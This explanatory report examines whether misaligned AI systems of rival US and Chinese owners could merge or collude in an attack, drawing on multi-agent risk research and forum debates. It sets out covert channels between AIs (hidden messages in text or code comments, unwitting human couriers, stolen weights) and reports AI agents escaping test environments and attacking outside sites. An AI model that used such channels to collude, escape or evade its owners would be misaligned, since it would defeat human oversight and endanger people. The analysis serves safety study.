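# Could AI systems owned by rival powers merge or join in an attack?

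## The question and the argument from rivalry

AI safety, the study of how AI might do serious harm and how to prevent it, includes the question of whether AI systems owned by rival powers could join in attacking people. Competing firms, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and both governments treat AI as a matter of national power. A system's owner is the state or firm that runs it and can change it or shut it down. Owners increasingly run their systems as agents, which are copies of an AI model that take actions, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by 44 researchers, points out that developers still test their systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another.

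Some people are reassured by the rivalry, because two systems from different makers, on separate networks, working for governments that distrust each other, seem unlikely to conspire. Critics reply that sufficiently capable systems would cooperate anyway, because they could have more in common with each other than with their owners.

This question concerns attacks that the owners did not order. If Washington or Beijing orders its AI to strike a target, that is an act of war with a new weapon, and states have their usual reasons to hold back. A single owner's agents have already attacked without orders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For rival owners' systems to join in an unordered attack, systems on both sides must be misaligned, which means that they pursue goals their developers or owners did not intend. Having a goal here only means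 acting in ways that reliably steer towards some result. An attack can also be half-ordered, when one government sets its own system to recruit the other's. The recruited system still acts against its owner, so most of the obstacles below apply to it, but the recruiting system does not need to hide its actions from its own government.

### Four ways for several systems to do harm

People use "teaming up" to describe four different things AIs might do. The most complete is merging, in which two or more systems replace themselves with a single system, or hand control to it, and the new system serves some combination of their goals. For example, an American and a Chinese system might secretly train a successor and give it full access to both their networks. There would then be only one party, so it would have no partner to betray.

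In explicit coordination, the systems stay separate and exchange messages or agree on terms. For example, one might agree to disable a satellite network and the other to disable a power grid at the same hour.

In tacit coordination, each party predicts what the other will do, or reacts to what it has done, without communicating. Suppose an American system that watches for intrusions detects that its Chinese counterpart has stopped reporting certain anomalies, and then stops reporting the matching ones itself. Each system now covers for the other, and would start reporting again if the other did.

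Finally, several systems can do harm at the same time without coordinating. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to the market and to one another helped drive American share prices down sharply, and prices recovered within the hour. Hammond and colleagues class that episode under network effects and destabilising dynamics rather than collusion. If two rival military systems had the same flaw and both misread the same false radar signal, they too could do harm without coordinating.

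From outside, tacit coordination and a shared flaw can look identical. Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions can become correlated only if information has passed between the systems somehow, but that a common cause can supply this information as well as a message can. A workable test is whether either system would have acted differently if it had expected the other to hold back. The answer affects which preventive measures would work. Cutting every cable between two countries would stop most explicit coordination, but it would do less against tacit coordination, since each system might still observe the other's behaviour. It would do nothing against a flaw that both systems had from the start.

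A joint attack is a harmful action by several AI systems that depends on each system doing its part. Two systems that break down on the same day might kill as many people, but that is a different problem with different remedies.

### Collusion, miscoordination and conflict

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how much the agents' objectives overlap. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to fit their actions together. In conflict, agents with different but overlapping objectives fail to cooperate, meaning that another possible outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate when people do not want them to.

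The word "collusion" usually suggests secrecy and a broken rule, as when firms fix prices. Hammond and colleagues use it more loosely for AI, because it may be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading program and the law may not yet forbid what the program does. Their definition also covers systems that cooperate against people's wishes but never had conflicting interests, and so had no rivalry to overcome.

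Collusion is a failure from the owners' point of view, but it requires the systems to cooperate successfully, so a joint attack can fail through miscoordination or conflict. Two experiments in the survey suggest how easily this can happen. In one, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the driving rules of different countries. The American rules told drivers to pull right for an ambulance, and the Indian rules told them to pull left. Both copies had the same aim, to clear a path. Untrained copies failed in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the nationally trained pair failed in 31 of 40. In the other experiment, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on sharing a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

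These results support the argument from rivalry, since national training broke cooperation between systems with the same goal. But the models were weak by current standards, and the two drivers had to act without any earlier dealings with each other. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as systems get better at communicating and at predicting others, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable.

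### What a joint attack would need

The argument from rivalry breaks a joint attack down into five requirements:

1. goals that the owners do not control
2. a reason to prefer joint action to waiting or defecting
3. a channel
4. grounds for trust
5. the means to act

Its proponents hold that separate owners make every one of them harder to meet.

If one firm runs all the systems, a single training mistake can give every copy the wrong goals, but if two rivals run them, two development teams have to make such a mistake during the same period. Each team also has an urgent reason to avoid it, because a state that plans to rely on AI in a confrontation needs its AI to obey.

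Even if both teams fail, each system could wait to attack until it is more capable or the owners grow careless. It could also defect from the joint plan, for example by reporting it or seizing the gains. Rivalry makes defection more tempting, because a government would value proof that its adversary's AI was in revolt. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how competition authorities encourage firms to defect through leniency programmes, which offer immunity or a reduced fine to the first member of a cartel that confesses. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros for fixing prices; MAN, which had revealed the cartel, escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion. An AI system that admits to having plotted lacks the assurance of leniency that MAN had, and its owner may well retrain it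 or shut it down.

Two agents that share one owner's servers and files can easily find a channel between them. Rival states filter and monitor the links between them, and may keep their most sensitive systems behind an air gap, with no network connection to the outside. But if two systems are allowed to exchange anything, such as a shipping schedule, they may be able to hide other messages in it. Idowu and colleagues point to research in which language models hid secrets inside ordinary-looking text, so that an overseer could not detect the exchange.

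The two systems would also need to trust each other. Economists and political scientists call it a commitment problem when a deal that would benefit both sides fails because neither can be sure the other will keep it later. No court would enforce a bargain between two rebelling systems. Neither system can readily inspect the other's model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, because both owners guard them. Either owner might retrain its system, so a partner that is sincere today may behave differently next week. The American system also has no obvious way to tell whether a message comes from the Chinese system or from an intelligence officer running a sting. Any method of finding out might also help the human overseers, who would like to know the same thing.

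The argument is weakest on the means to act. Each system needs access to something that can do damage, and enough time to use it before its owner intervenes. Owners who fear a foreign attack do harden their networks, which helps. But rivalry also gives them a reason to hand their systems more power, so on this point rival owners could be more dangerous than friendly ones. Hammond and colleagues observe that the incentives behind a conflict push the parties to adopt AI for an advantage, and they cite language-model tools for military planning that the American firm Palantir has already built.

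### How far the conclusion depends on independence

Much of the argument's force comes from multiplying probabilities. Suppose each of the five requirements has a 30% chance of being met, a figure used only for illustration because nobody has measured any of them. If the five are independent, so that meeting one doesn't change the chance of meeting the others, the chance of meeting all five is 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about 0.24%. If a single common cause instead makes all five happen or none, each requirement still has a 30% chance, but the chance of meeting all five is also 30%, more than a hundred times higher.

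The general rule is that the chance of the whole chain equals the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. Most realistic cases lie between the extremes, and a modest amount of dependence goes a long way:

| How the five steps are linked | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0.24% |
| One chance in ten that a common cause decides all five; otherwise independent | 3.2% |
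| 30% for the first step, then 70% for each later step once the earlier ones have happened | 7.2% |
| A common cause decides all five | 30% |

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, names one possible common cause in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). AI developers share their training techniques and their alignment techniques (the methods they use to give a system the goals they intend), and these "may fail in a correlated way". He is answering the objection that many AI systems could keep each other in check as people do, and he points out that people vary enormously. Because training is expensive, all systems may even derive from a very small number of base models. If so, two rival owners' systems could go wrong for the same reason, and meeting the requirement about goals would take something much closer to one failure than to two. Amodei does not estimate how strong the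 correlation is.

Another candidate is the way developers train agents to work in teams. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, warns that such training, though useful, can generalise into coordination that nobody sanctioned. Such a habit could affect both motive and trust. General capability is a third candidate, because a system that is good at finding hidden channels is probably also good at judging a partner and at gaining access to things its owner meant to keep from it.

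Dependence between the requirements can also help the owners. If searching for a channel exposes a system, then meeting one requirement makes the rest less likely to be met, and the true figure is below 0.24%. But 0.24% is the chance for a single opportunity. Over a hundred independent opportunities, the chance of at least one success would be about 22%.

### Drexler's conditions for collusion

The five requirements set out what an attack needs, but they give little help in judging whether a particular pair of systems is likely to collude. For that, this report uses a list by K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote the early books on nanotechnology and later worked on AI at Oxford. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives five conditions that help collusion and five opposites that disrupt it. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates the list and adds a sixth pair, on communication.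 The examples here apply the list to the systems of two rival states.

1. Few actors help collusion and many disrupt it. One American and one Chinese system need a single understanding between them, while forty systems spread across two armed forces would need a great many.
2. Collusion is easier when part of the group is enough, and harder when one defector can ruin it. If two systems can bring down a payment network whatever a third does, the third hardly matters; if the third can warn either government in time, it matters a great deal.
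3. Similar actors, with shared histories and objectives, collude more easily than diverse or opposed ones. Two states might each adapt the same open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, and the resulting systems could predict each other better than two built separately from the ground up.
4. Free communication helps, and constrained communication disrupts. Two systems that can both write to one public code repository have somewhere to make a plan, which two systems behind air gaps lack.
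5. Repeated decisions with observable actions help, and single, unobserved moves disrupt. Two systems that direct patrols in the same strait every day can test each other's restraint and answer in kind, whereas two that each make one secret decision to launch cannot.
6. Common knowledge of all this helps, and its absence disrupts. Even if both states' systems are ready to cooperate, neither can count on it unless each knows how the other is placed, knows that the other knows, and so on.

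Economists' work on cartels supports much of the list. In the models that Idowu and colleagues summarise, firms collude most easily when they are few, meet repeatedly and can observe one another. Auctions show why observation matters. In an open auction, members of a bidding ring can immediately see a member break their agreement and retaliate, whereas under sealed bids a member can undercut the others and win before they find out. The economists also list conditions that Drexler leaves out, including clear gains for every member and a credible way to punish cheats. Punishment looks especially difficult for AI systems with rival owners. A cartel can respond to a cheat with a price war, but an AI system exposed by its partner may be unable to retaliate because it has been shut down.

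Drexler wrote the list for "oracles", systems that only answer questions, so applying it to rival states is an extension. Drexler wanted to show that people could use several superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than people) to work on hard problems, including AI safety, without trusting any one of them. In the proposed architecture, varied systems compete to suggest answers and varied critics challenge those answers. Any single critic may expose a deception. The designers also limit which components can communicate with each other, use fixed models that carry no memory from one problem to the next, and give each component only the information its task requires. Drexler's conclusion that designers can readily avoid collusion depends on an assumption made from the outset, that they can control what information reaches each system.

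Nobody designs the relationship between American and Chinese AI systems, but rivalry may create some of the conditions that disrupt collusion, such as opposed objectives, secrecy and restricted links. It does not create all of them. There are few actors, since the two powers have only a handful of leading developers. Their systems may interact for years, and agents that remember past dealings and act in the world differ greatly from systems that only answer questions and keep no memory. In Drexler's architecture, a system that catches another in a deception reports to the people who were about to rely on the answer. A Chinese system that discovered an American system plotting against its American owner would report to Beijing, which might prefer to keep the discovery secret.

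## What separates American and Chinese AI systems, and what connects them

The argument from rivalry depends on there being a wide gap between the two sides' systems. The United States and China are the natural test case because they have most of the leading AI developers and have spent years putting up barriers to each other's technology. Some of these barriers prevent systems on the two sides from exchanging messages. Others deny a system that is set on doing harm the access it would need. Governments and companies put up nearly all of them with people such as customers, competitors and spies in mind, so any protection they give against AI systems looking for a partner is unplanned.

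### Rules on who may use which models

The best-known American developers do not sell to China. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that OpenAI's products are unavailable there. Anthropic found that Chinese companies were avoiding its ban through subsidiaries in other countries, so Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to any company that is more than 50% owned by firms from a country it does not serve, wherever the company operates.

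These bans stop law-abiding customers, but a lot of traffic gets past them. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation (training one model on another's answers). It attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has rejected suggestions that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation. Traffic on that scale is easy to notice, and Anthropic has become better at blocking it. But two systems might need only a dozen exchanges to agree on a plan, and those would be much harder to tell apart from ordinary customers' exchanges.

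The US government has also briefly restricted access directly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign staff (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The order came after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 point out software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that general access to Fable 5 would return the next day. The Commerce Department reserves the right to reimpose licensing, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

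The order was meant to stop foreigners from using the models, but in practice ordinary customers could not run Fable 5 at all for more than two weeks. Any plot that relied on copies working for customers would have lost those copies overnight. The order would not have affected copies running inside the company or on a thief's machines.

China's rules restrict movement in the other direction. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists outright bans on exporting, among other things, high-performance agents for defence or core government systems. Other technologies would need a licence. These include the weights, source code and architecture of any model that passes one of three thresholds:

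- at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights)
- a place in the world's top ten on certain measures

No released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that the largest reached about a fifth of the threshold, and counts four models above 2 trillion parameters.

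Two entries on the licence list sound as if they were written with AI collusion in mind. One covers agents that work together, and the other covers advanced steganography, the hiding of data inside images and video. But the draft only controls the sale or transfer of these techniques abroad, so an agent in China could still use both.

The list was still a draft when Akin described it on 20 November, five days after the deadline for comments. One part has applied since 16 October, requiring exporters to register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with state television, reports that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed their registration by 22 October. Under the draft, foreigners may still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, because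 the ministries do not count that as export. They do count installing the model on servers abroad.

All these rules bind companies and people, and a system already hiding from its owner would ignore them. They would affect a plot only indirectly, by reducing lawful traffic between the two countries' systems and so making an unusual exchange easier to notice.

### Filters, separate networks and different chips

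China filters internet traffic at its borders with a system foreigners call the Great Firewall, which blocks the addresses of listed sites and gives false answers when a computer looks up their names. It can usually see the destination of an encrypted connection but not the contents, so any foreign site that stays open is a possible place to leave a message. GitHub, an American site where programmers store and share code, has remained largely reachable because Chinese software companies depend on it. Hugging Face became unreachable from mainland China in 2023, but Chinese developers have kept publishing their models there, so at least some of them can still reach it.

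Classified networks are a much stronger barrier. The American armed forces run theirs on separate machines with their own encryption, and China's presumably do something similar. But a military system is little use without fresh data, so satellite images, news reports and software updates have to come in from less secure networks. Some installations bring them in through a data diode, which has a light source on one side and a sensor on the other, so information can physically travel in only one direction.

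A one-way link would make it harder for two AI systems to conspire. Suppose a Chinese system hid an offer in a public report that an American military system later read. The American system could not reply through the link, so the Chinese system would have to look for a visible sign of agreement, such as a change in patrol patterns. The two would then be relying more on tacit coordination than on messages.

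Hardware also separates the two sides. Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it began case-by-case review of applications to export the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping such chips to China, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. Beijing also limits imports to help its own chipmakers, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market by August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

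Differences between American and Chinese chips make it harder for an AI system to run on the other side's machines. The weights carry over because they are only numbers, but the software that does the calculations has to suit the chip. Engineers routinely adapt such software, and a capable coding agent could probably do much of the work. The type of chip doesn't affect whether the systems can send each other messages.

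Under a newer American rule, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to give Chinese companies remote use of advanced American chips above a threshold equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s. Centres that were already selling such access have until mid-February 2027 to get one. The rule also applies where a centre uses the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Moonshot, which prefers to rent its training capacity overseas, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to a person with knowledge of its operations.

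### A large model and a small message

Many of these barriers are obstacles to moving something big. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, it takes 8,000 seconds to send, or about 2.2 hours. A proposal to cooperate, with terms and a timetable, might fill four kilobytes, roughly two pages of text. At slower speeds the difference starts to matter:

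| Speed of the connection | Model of one terabyte | Message of four kilobytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.00003 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.03 seconds |
| 100 bits per second, hidden in other traffic | about 2,500 years | about 5 minutes |

Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy them and would probably be noticed. Such a limit can make it impractical to steal a whole model, but no workable limit is low enough to stop someone from sending out two pages of text.

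Once a model has arrived, it also needs chips to run on. A terabyte of weights just fits in the memory of one ordinary AI server with eight H200s, but takes two servers with eight H100s each. Someone renting 750 H100s, about as many as the American rule allows without a licence, could therefore keep more than forty copies running. At a typical 40% of their top speed, those chips perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so training a joint successor from scratch with 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to two systems trying to build a successor in secret on rented chips, but hardly an obstacle to a system trying to hide abroad.

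The amount of data that must be sent does not rule out every kind of merger. If one system hands control to the other, it may need to send only passwords and access keys, which are smaller than the message proposing the merger. But the first system's owner can cancel the keys, and the system that received them would then control nothing.

### What already crosses the border

Many American companies already use Chinese AI models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) highlights figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to different AI models. In August, 60% of its American traffic, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.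 Chinese models' true share of American use is hard to know, because OpenRouter's records don't cover downloaded models that companies run on their own machines. Price is a large part of the Chinese models' appeal, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

The committees looked closely at three companies. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi and disclosed this only after the release, Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for a customer service agent. The delivery company DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models.

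These copies are Chinese in origin but have American owners. A downloaded model is a file with no connection back to Beijing, but its spread means that both sides have closely related systems. If Moonshot's training left a harmful tendency in Kimi, the same tendency could appear in a Chinese ministry and an American start-up without the two systems communicating. Drexler also lists this kind of similarity among the conditions that favour collusion.

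Shared weights also reduce the amount of data that has to be transferred. Engineers often store a retrained model as a file of changes to the original, and this file can be less than a hundredth of the model's size. Ten gigabytes of changes would take 80 seconds to send over a gigabit connection, and any machine that already had the original could then run the new version.

DoorDash treats all inputs to and outputs from these models as untrusted, and checks each file against a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash can confirm that the company has the model the developer published, but not what the developer trained into it. Uren finds the House report vague on the security risks because its warning that ordinary evaluations may miss hidden problems is true of models from anywhere.

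The report recommends banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but these recommendations are not law. Only DeepSeek's technology is currently excluded from federal civilian agencies, under a Department of Homeland Security order, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The supply of Chinese models may shrink before any such US ban takes effect. Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. But nobody can recall the models that companies have already downloaded.

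Shared cloud infrastructure puts American and Chinese AI systems in the same buildings. Z.AI offers its models on Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). American developers rent machines in the same cloud. Cloud companies keep their customers' programs apart, so sharing a building does not in itself give two agents a channel. But both can usually reach the public internet, where a channel between them is easy to imagine. Coding agents in both countries read and add to the same open-source projects, so one could leave a note in a comment or in an odd choice of variable names, and the other could find it during its normal work.

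Barriers to contact also fail when an agent escapes the environment its owner or tester built for it. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute but did not try to break into other companies' websites. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported cases in the summer of 2026 in which their models escaped controls and attacked outside sites.

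Smuggled chips weaken the hardware barrier. Researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* says the finding supports earlier claims by US officials about DeepSeek and Moonshot. Some Chinese data centres may therefore be able to run an American model with little or no conversion, though smuggling does not provide a channel for messages.

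Theft would connect the two sides more closely than anything else here. If Chinese spies stole the weights of an American model, China would have an exact copy, with the same goals and habits of reasoning. At least one developer has already lost control of its weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Thieves wouldn't even need a fast connection, because a terabyte fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp, which a person can carry onto a plane.

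People can also carry messages between the systems, knowingly or not. A system might pay or persuade an employee to pass something on, but the employee might report the attempt. Using someone who suspects nothing is safer. For example, an American official might use an AI system to draft a trade proposal, and the Chinese ministry that receives it might use its own system to translate and summarise the text. Information would then have passed from one state's system to the other's through an official channel. Human editing along the way would damage a message hidden in the wording, but a short one could survive if the sender repeated it often enough.

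### Air gaps and nuclear command

Commercial systems are thus poorly separated. Nuclear command systems, through which leaders receive warnings and send orders to nuclear forces, are at the opposite extreme. Their details are secret, but both governments have strong reasons to keep them off the public internet. An air gap, which is the physical isolation of a system from outside networks, keeps outside agents from logging in and inside agents from sending anything out.

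Keeping a network off the internet does not stop people from carrying malware into it. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 and which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, reached machines with no internet connection, most likely on USB drives. In 2008 an infected flash drive put another worm, agent.btz, onto classified and unclassified American military networks. In both cases the attackers needed an employee or contractor to plug something in. AI systems trying to communicate across such a gap would also need someone to carry the message in, and then another person to bring back the reply. Stuxnet could work with little outside contact because its makers had built the plan into it. Two AI systems that still had to negotiate a plan would have a much harder time, because each round of offers could take weeks.

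Air gaps are therefore good at preventing two-way communication but less good at keeping out a single piece of software. To attack jointly, AI systems separated by air gaps would have to agree on a plan beforehand or be similar enough to arrive at the same plan separately.

### Which barriers limit action

The best-known barrier to action is a political promise. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). If both states keep to it, two misaligned systems that communicated with each other would still be unable to launch nuclear weapons, because a person has to take the final step.

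The promise is a joint statement of principle, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. When President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the Chinese account of the meeting affirmed that AI must remain under human control. The American account announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with an exchange due by November. War on the Rocks points out that the new arrangements also lack means of enforcement or verification.

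The wording also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the work that leads up to it, such as interpreting radar and satellite data. Output from a system that cannot launch a missile might still convince the people who can that an attack is on its way. If American and Chinese warning systems both indicated a launch by the other side, each government could read the other's preparations as confirmation. In an analysis cited in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote that both states are showing signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The statement also does not cover drones, cyber weapons or other non-nuclear weapons.

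Military systems in general, then, have strong barriers to contact, but their barriers to action are strong mainly where nuclear weapons are concerned. Commercial systems have weak barriers to contact, and the main limit on their actions is the permissions each customer sets. An agent that can only answer questions about holiday bookings can do little harm, however many foreign systems it reaches. But companies also give agents more dangerous access, such as the ability to change the software of a bank or a power company, because it saves work.

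Open-weight models do the most to bring American and Chinese AI closer together, and they are also the hardest to shut down. In June 2026, one order to one company ended all customers' access to Fable 5. No single order could do that to an open-weight model, because every company running a copy would have to switch off its own, and copies on private machines may not appear in anyone's records.

Military and commercial systems are also partly connected. Armed forces buy software from contractors, and contractors use commercial coding tools. In their April letter to Anysphere, the House committees warned that suppliers to the US military could come to depend on models from Chinese laboratories. Code written with help from such a tool could pass a classified network's checks as an approved update, which an authorised employee would carry across the air gap.

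## The dispute over whether superintelligent systems would side with each other

Two systems that can reach each other despite these barriers still need a reason to work together against their owners. In 2022 and 2023, AI safety researchers argued, mostly on the online forum LessWrong, about whether systems far more capable than people would have one. Nobody could test such systems, so the researchers relied on game theory, history and guesses about how the systems would reason. Many were thinking of a single developer that uses several AIs to check each other, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to rival owners.

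### Yudkowsky against Drexler

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. It describes a "natural and obvious equilibrium" in which the 20 cooperate with each other and leave humans out. (In an equilibrium, no party would gain by changing only its own behaviour.) It argues that humans cannot join because they cannot reason reliably about what a superintelligence will do, so they cannot tell which promises it would keep.

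In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that wants to fill the universe with staples designs tiny machines, and a second AI, which wants paperclips, checks the designs for danger. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs, and a checker able to verify that commitment would have good reason to approve them.

Drexler posted his case for non-collusion on LessWrong later the same year. Yudkowsky replied that if 20 entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think people can get them to do otherwise. They might find a strategy that no human had thought of, but Yudkowsky doubted they would need one. They could coordinate tacitly if each simulated a range of minds that the others might have, estimated how likely those minds were to cooperate, and cooperated if the estimate was high enough.

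Drexler rejected this argument against the proposal. The claim was that some arrangements of AI systems prevent collusion, and describing one that fails does not show that they all do. Drexler wanted something close to a theorem before people gave up on the idea. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, had observed in 2015 that fear of collusion had already led researchers to dismiss promising approaches. Drexler also denied that the proposal works only for systems of limited intelligence.

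Yudkowsky agreed that nobody would prove that superintelligences would always cooperate with each other, since some possible set of 20 must include a defector. He cared more about which systems developers could build with current training methods. He argued that they might get fairly weak systems not to cooperate, but somebody else might build stronger ones six months later, and the weak systems would have to prevent those from destroying the world. Drexler proposed using the weaker systems to design and test defences, and building those defences before the stronger systems. The stronger systems could then make any plans, but would have few resources to carry them out.

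Yudkowsky also thought that setting AIs to spy on each other was dangerous in itself, because it requires them to think about deception and other minds. He thought it would be safer, though still not safe, to build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds.

Drexler's claim that some arrangements prevent collusion is little help when the AIs belong to rival states, because nobody designs the relationship between the two sides' systems. Yudkowsky's worry about teaching AIs to think about deception is more serious in this case, because intelligence agencies have an obvious use for systems that predict and mislead an adversary's AI.

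Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, makes two objections to Yudkowsky's view that such systems would cooperate with each other. First, early powerful systems will probably be too messy to understand each other by reading code, so they would have to study each other's behaviour with much the same tools people use. Second, developers can train systems to compete, and keep searching until they find one that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals, without relying on what an AI has an incentive to do. Yudkowsky therefore has to show both that the AIs would cooperate and that this kind of training would not produce working checks.

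The United States could use the same method to train a system to detect Chinese AI systems acting against people, and China could train one to detect American systems doing so. But neither would have many real plots to train on, so each would have to invent examples and hope they resembled real ones. If its own training had gone wrong, a system that was good at spotting disloyal foreign AIs would also be good at finding a partner.

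### Whether different goals make two AIs enemies

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in the same discussion that Yudkowsky was wrong to assume the AIs would side with each other against humans. In Cannell's view, misaligned systems would have more or less random long-term goals, so they would have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with people. Two systems that want to rebuild the universe in very different ways are rivals, and any alliance between them would end once one was strong enough to overpower the other. Cannell treated humans as one more party with its own goals. If one human faction faced two AIs, the humans would be as likely at the outset to ally with one AI against the other as the two AIs would be to ally against the humans.

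Cannell also expected developers to partly succeed with some of their systems. Suppose one AI wants to keep people alive but remove their pleasure, and another wants to keep them alive and increase it. A natural compromise would be to keep people alive and leave their pleasure unchanged. If each system's training has gone wrong in a different way, a coalition could treat people better than any of its members would alone. Cannell compared this to the Second World War, in which democracies that shared some values fought a looser alliance of dictatorships. Another commenter objected that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did much to win the war in Europe.

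Cannell's coalition might have a better chance if the systems had rival owners, since two separate teams are less likely to make exactly the same mistakes. But the benefit shrinks if both teams use the same flawed training techniques, the possibility Amodei raised. If neither system valued human life, they would have no reason to reach a compromise that helped people.

The reply to Cannell, which Yudkowsky endorsed, concerned what game theorists call a constant-sum game. In such a game the players' payoffs add up to the same total however it ends, so with two players, whatever one gains the other loses. Cannell had described two AIs with different long-term goals as being in a game of this kind. But suppose each AI values full control at 1 and everything else at 0:

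| Outcome | First AI | Second AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI takes control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second AI takes control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People shut both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AIs' combined payoff differs between outcomes, so the game is not constant-sum. If they overthrow people and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0 if it is shut down. They can therefore both gain from cooperating, even if they do not like each other or want similar things.

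The coin toss would be worthless only if each AI considered the other's victory as bad as its own was good. Its value would then be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as shutdown. The two AIs would need exactly opposite goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible and as few as possible. Cannell thought inverting an AI's goal mathematically would be easy but not useful. Yudkowsky thought doing so would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training gives.

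Cannell answered that the table leaves out the people, who win in the last row. Adding them as a third player with a payoff of 1 in that row makes every row total 1, so the game is constant-sum. The arithmetic is right, but it does not make the two AIs enemies, because any two players in a three-player constant-sum game can gain together if the third loses.

The main disagreement is about whether people would be as good an ally for an AI as another AI. Yudkowsky thought they would not, because AIs could predict each other much better than people could predict them. Cannell replied that if AIs were so far ahead, people would probably have little power left and would not matter as allies anyway. On both views, people have a role only while they have something to offer. At present, owners have a great deal to offer, including the chips and electricity their systems run on.

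### Joining a plot or reporting it

Splitting the gains may be better for an AI system than being shut down, but no better than reporting the plot. Another commenter pointed out that people would stop using a model they caught in an outright deception. Among 20 systems, many of which have never communicated, only one would have to tell the truth for people to stop using the rest.

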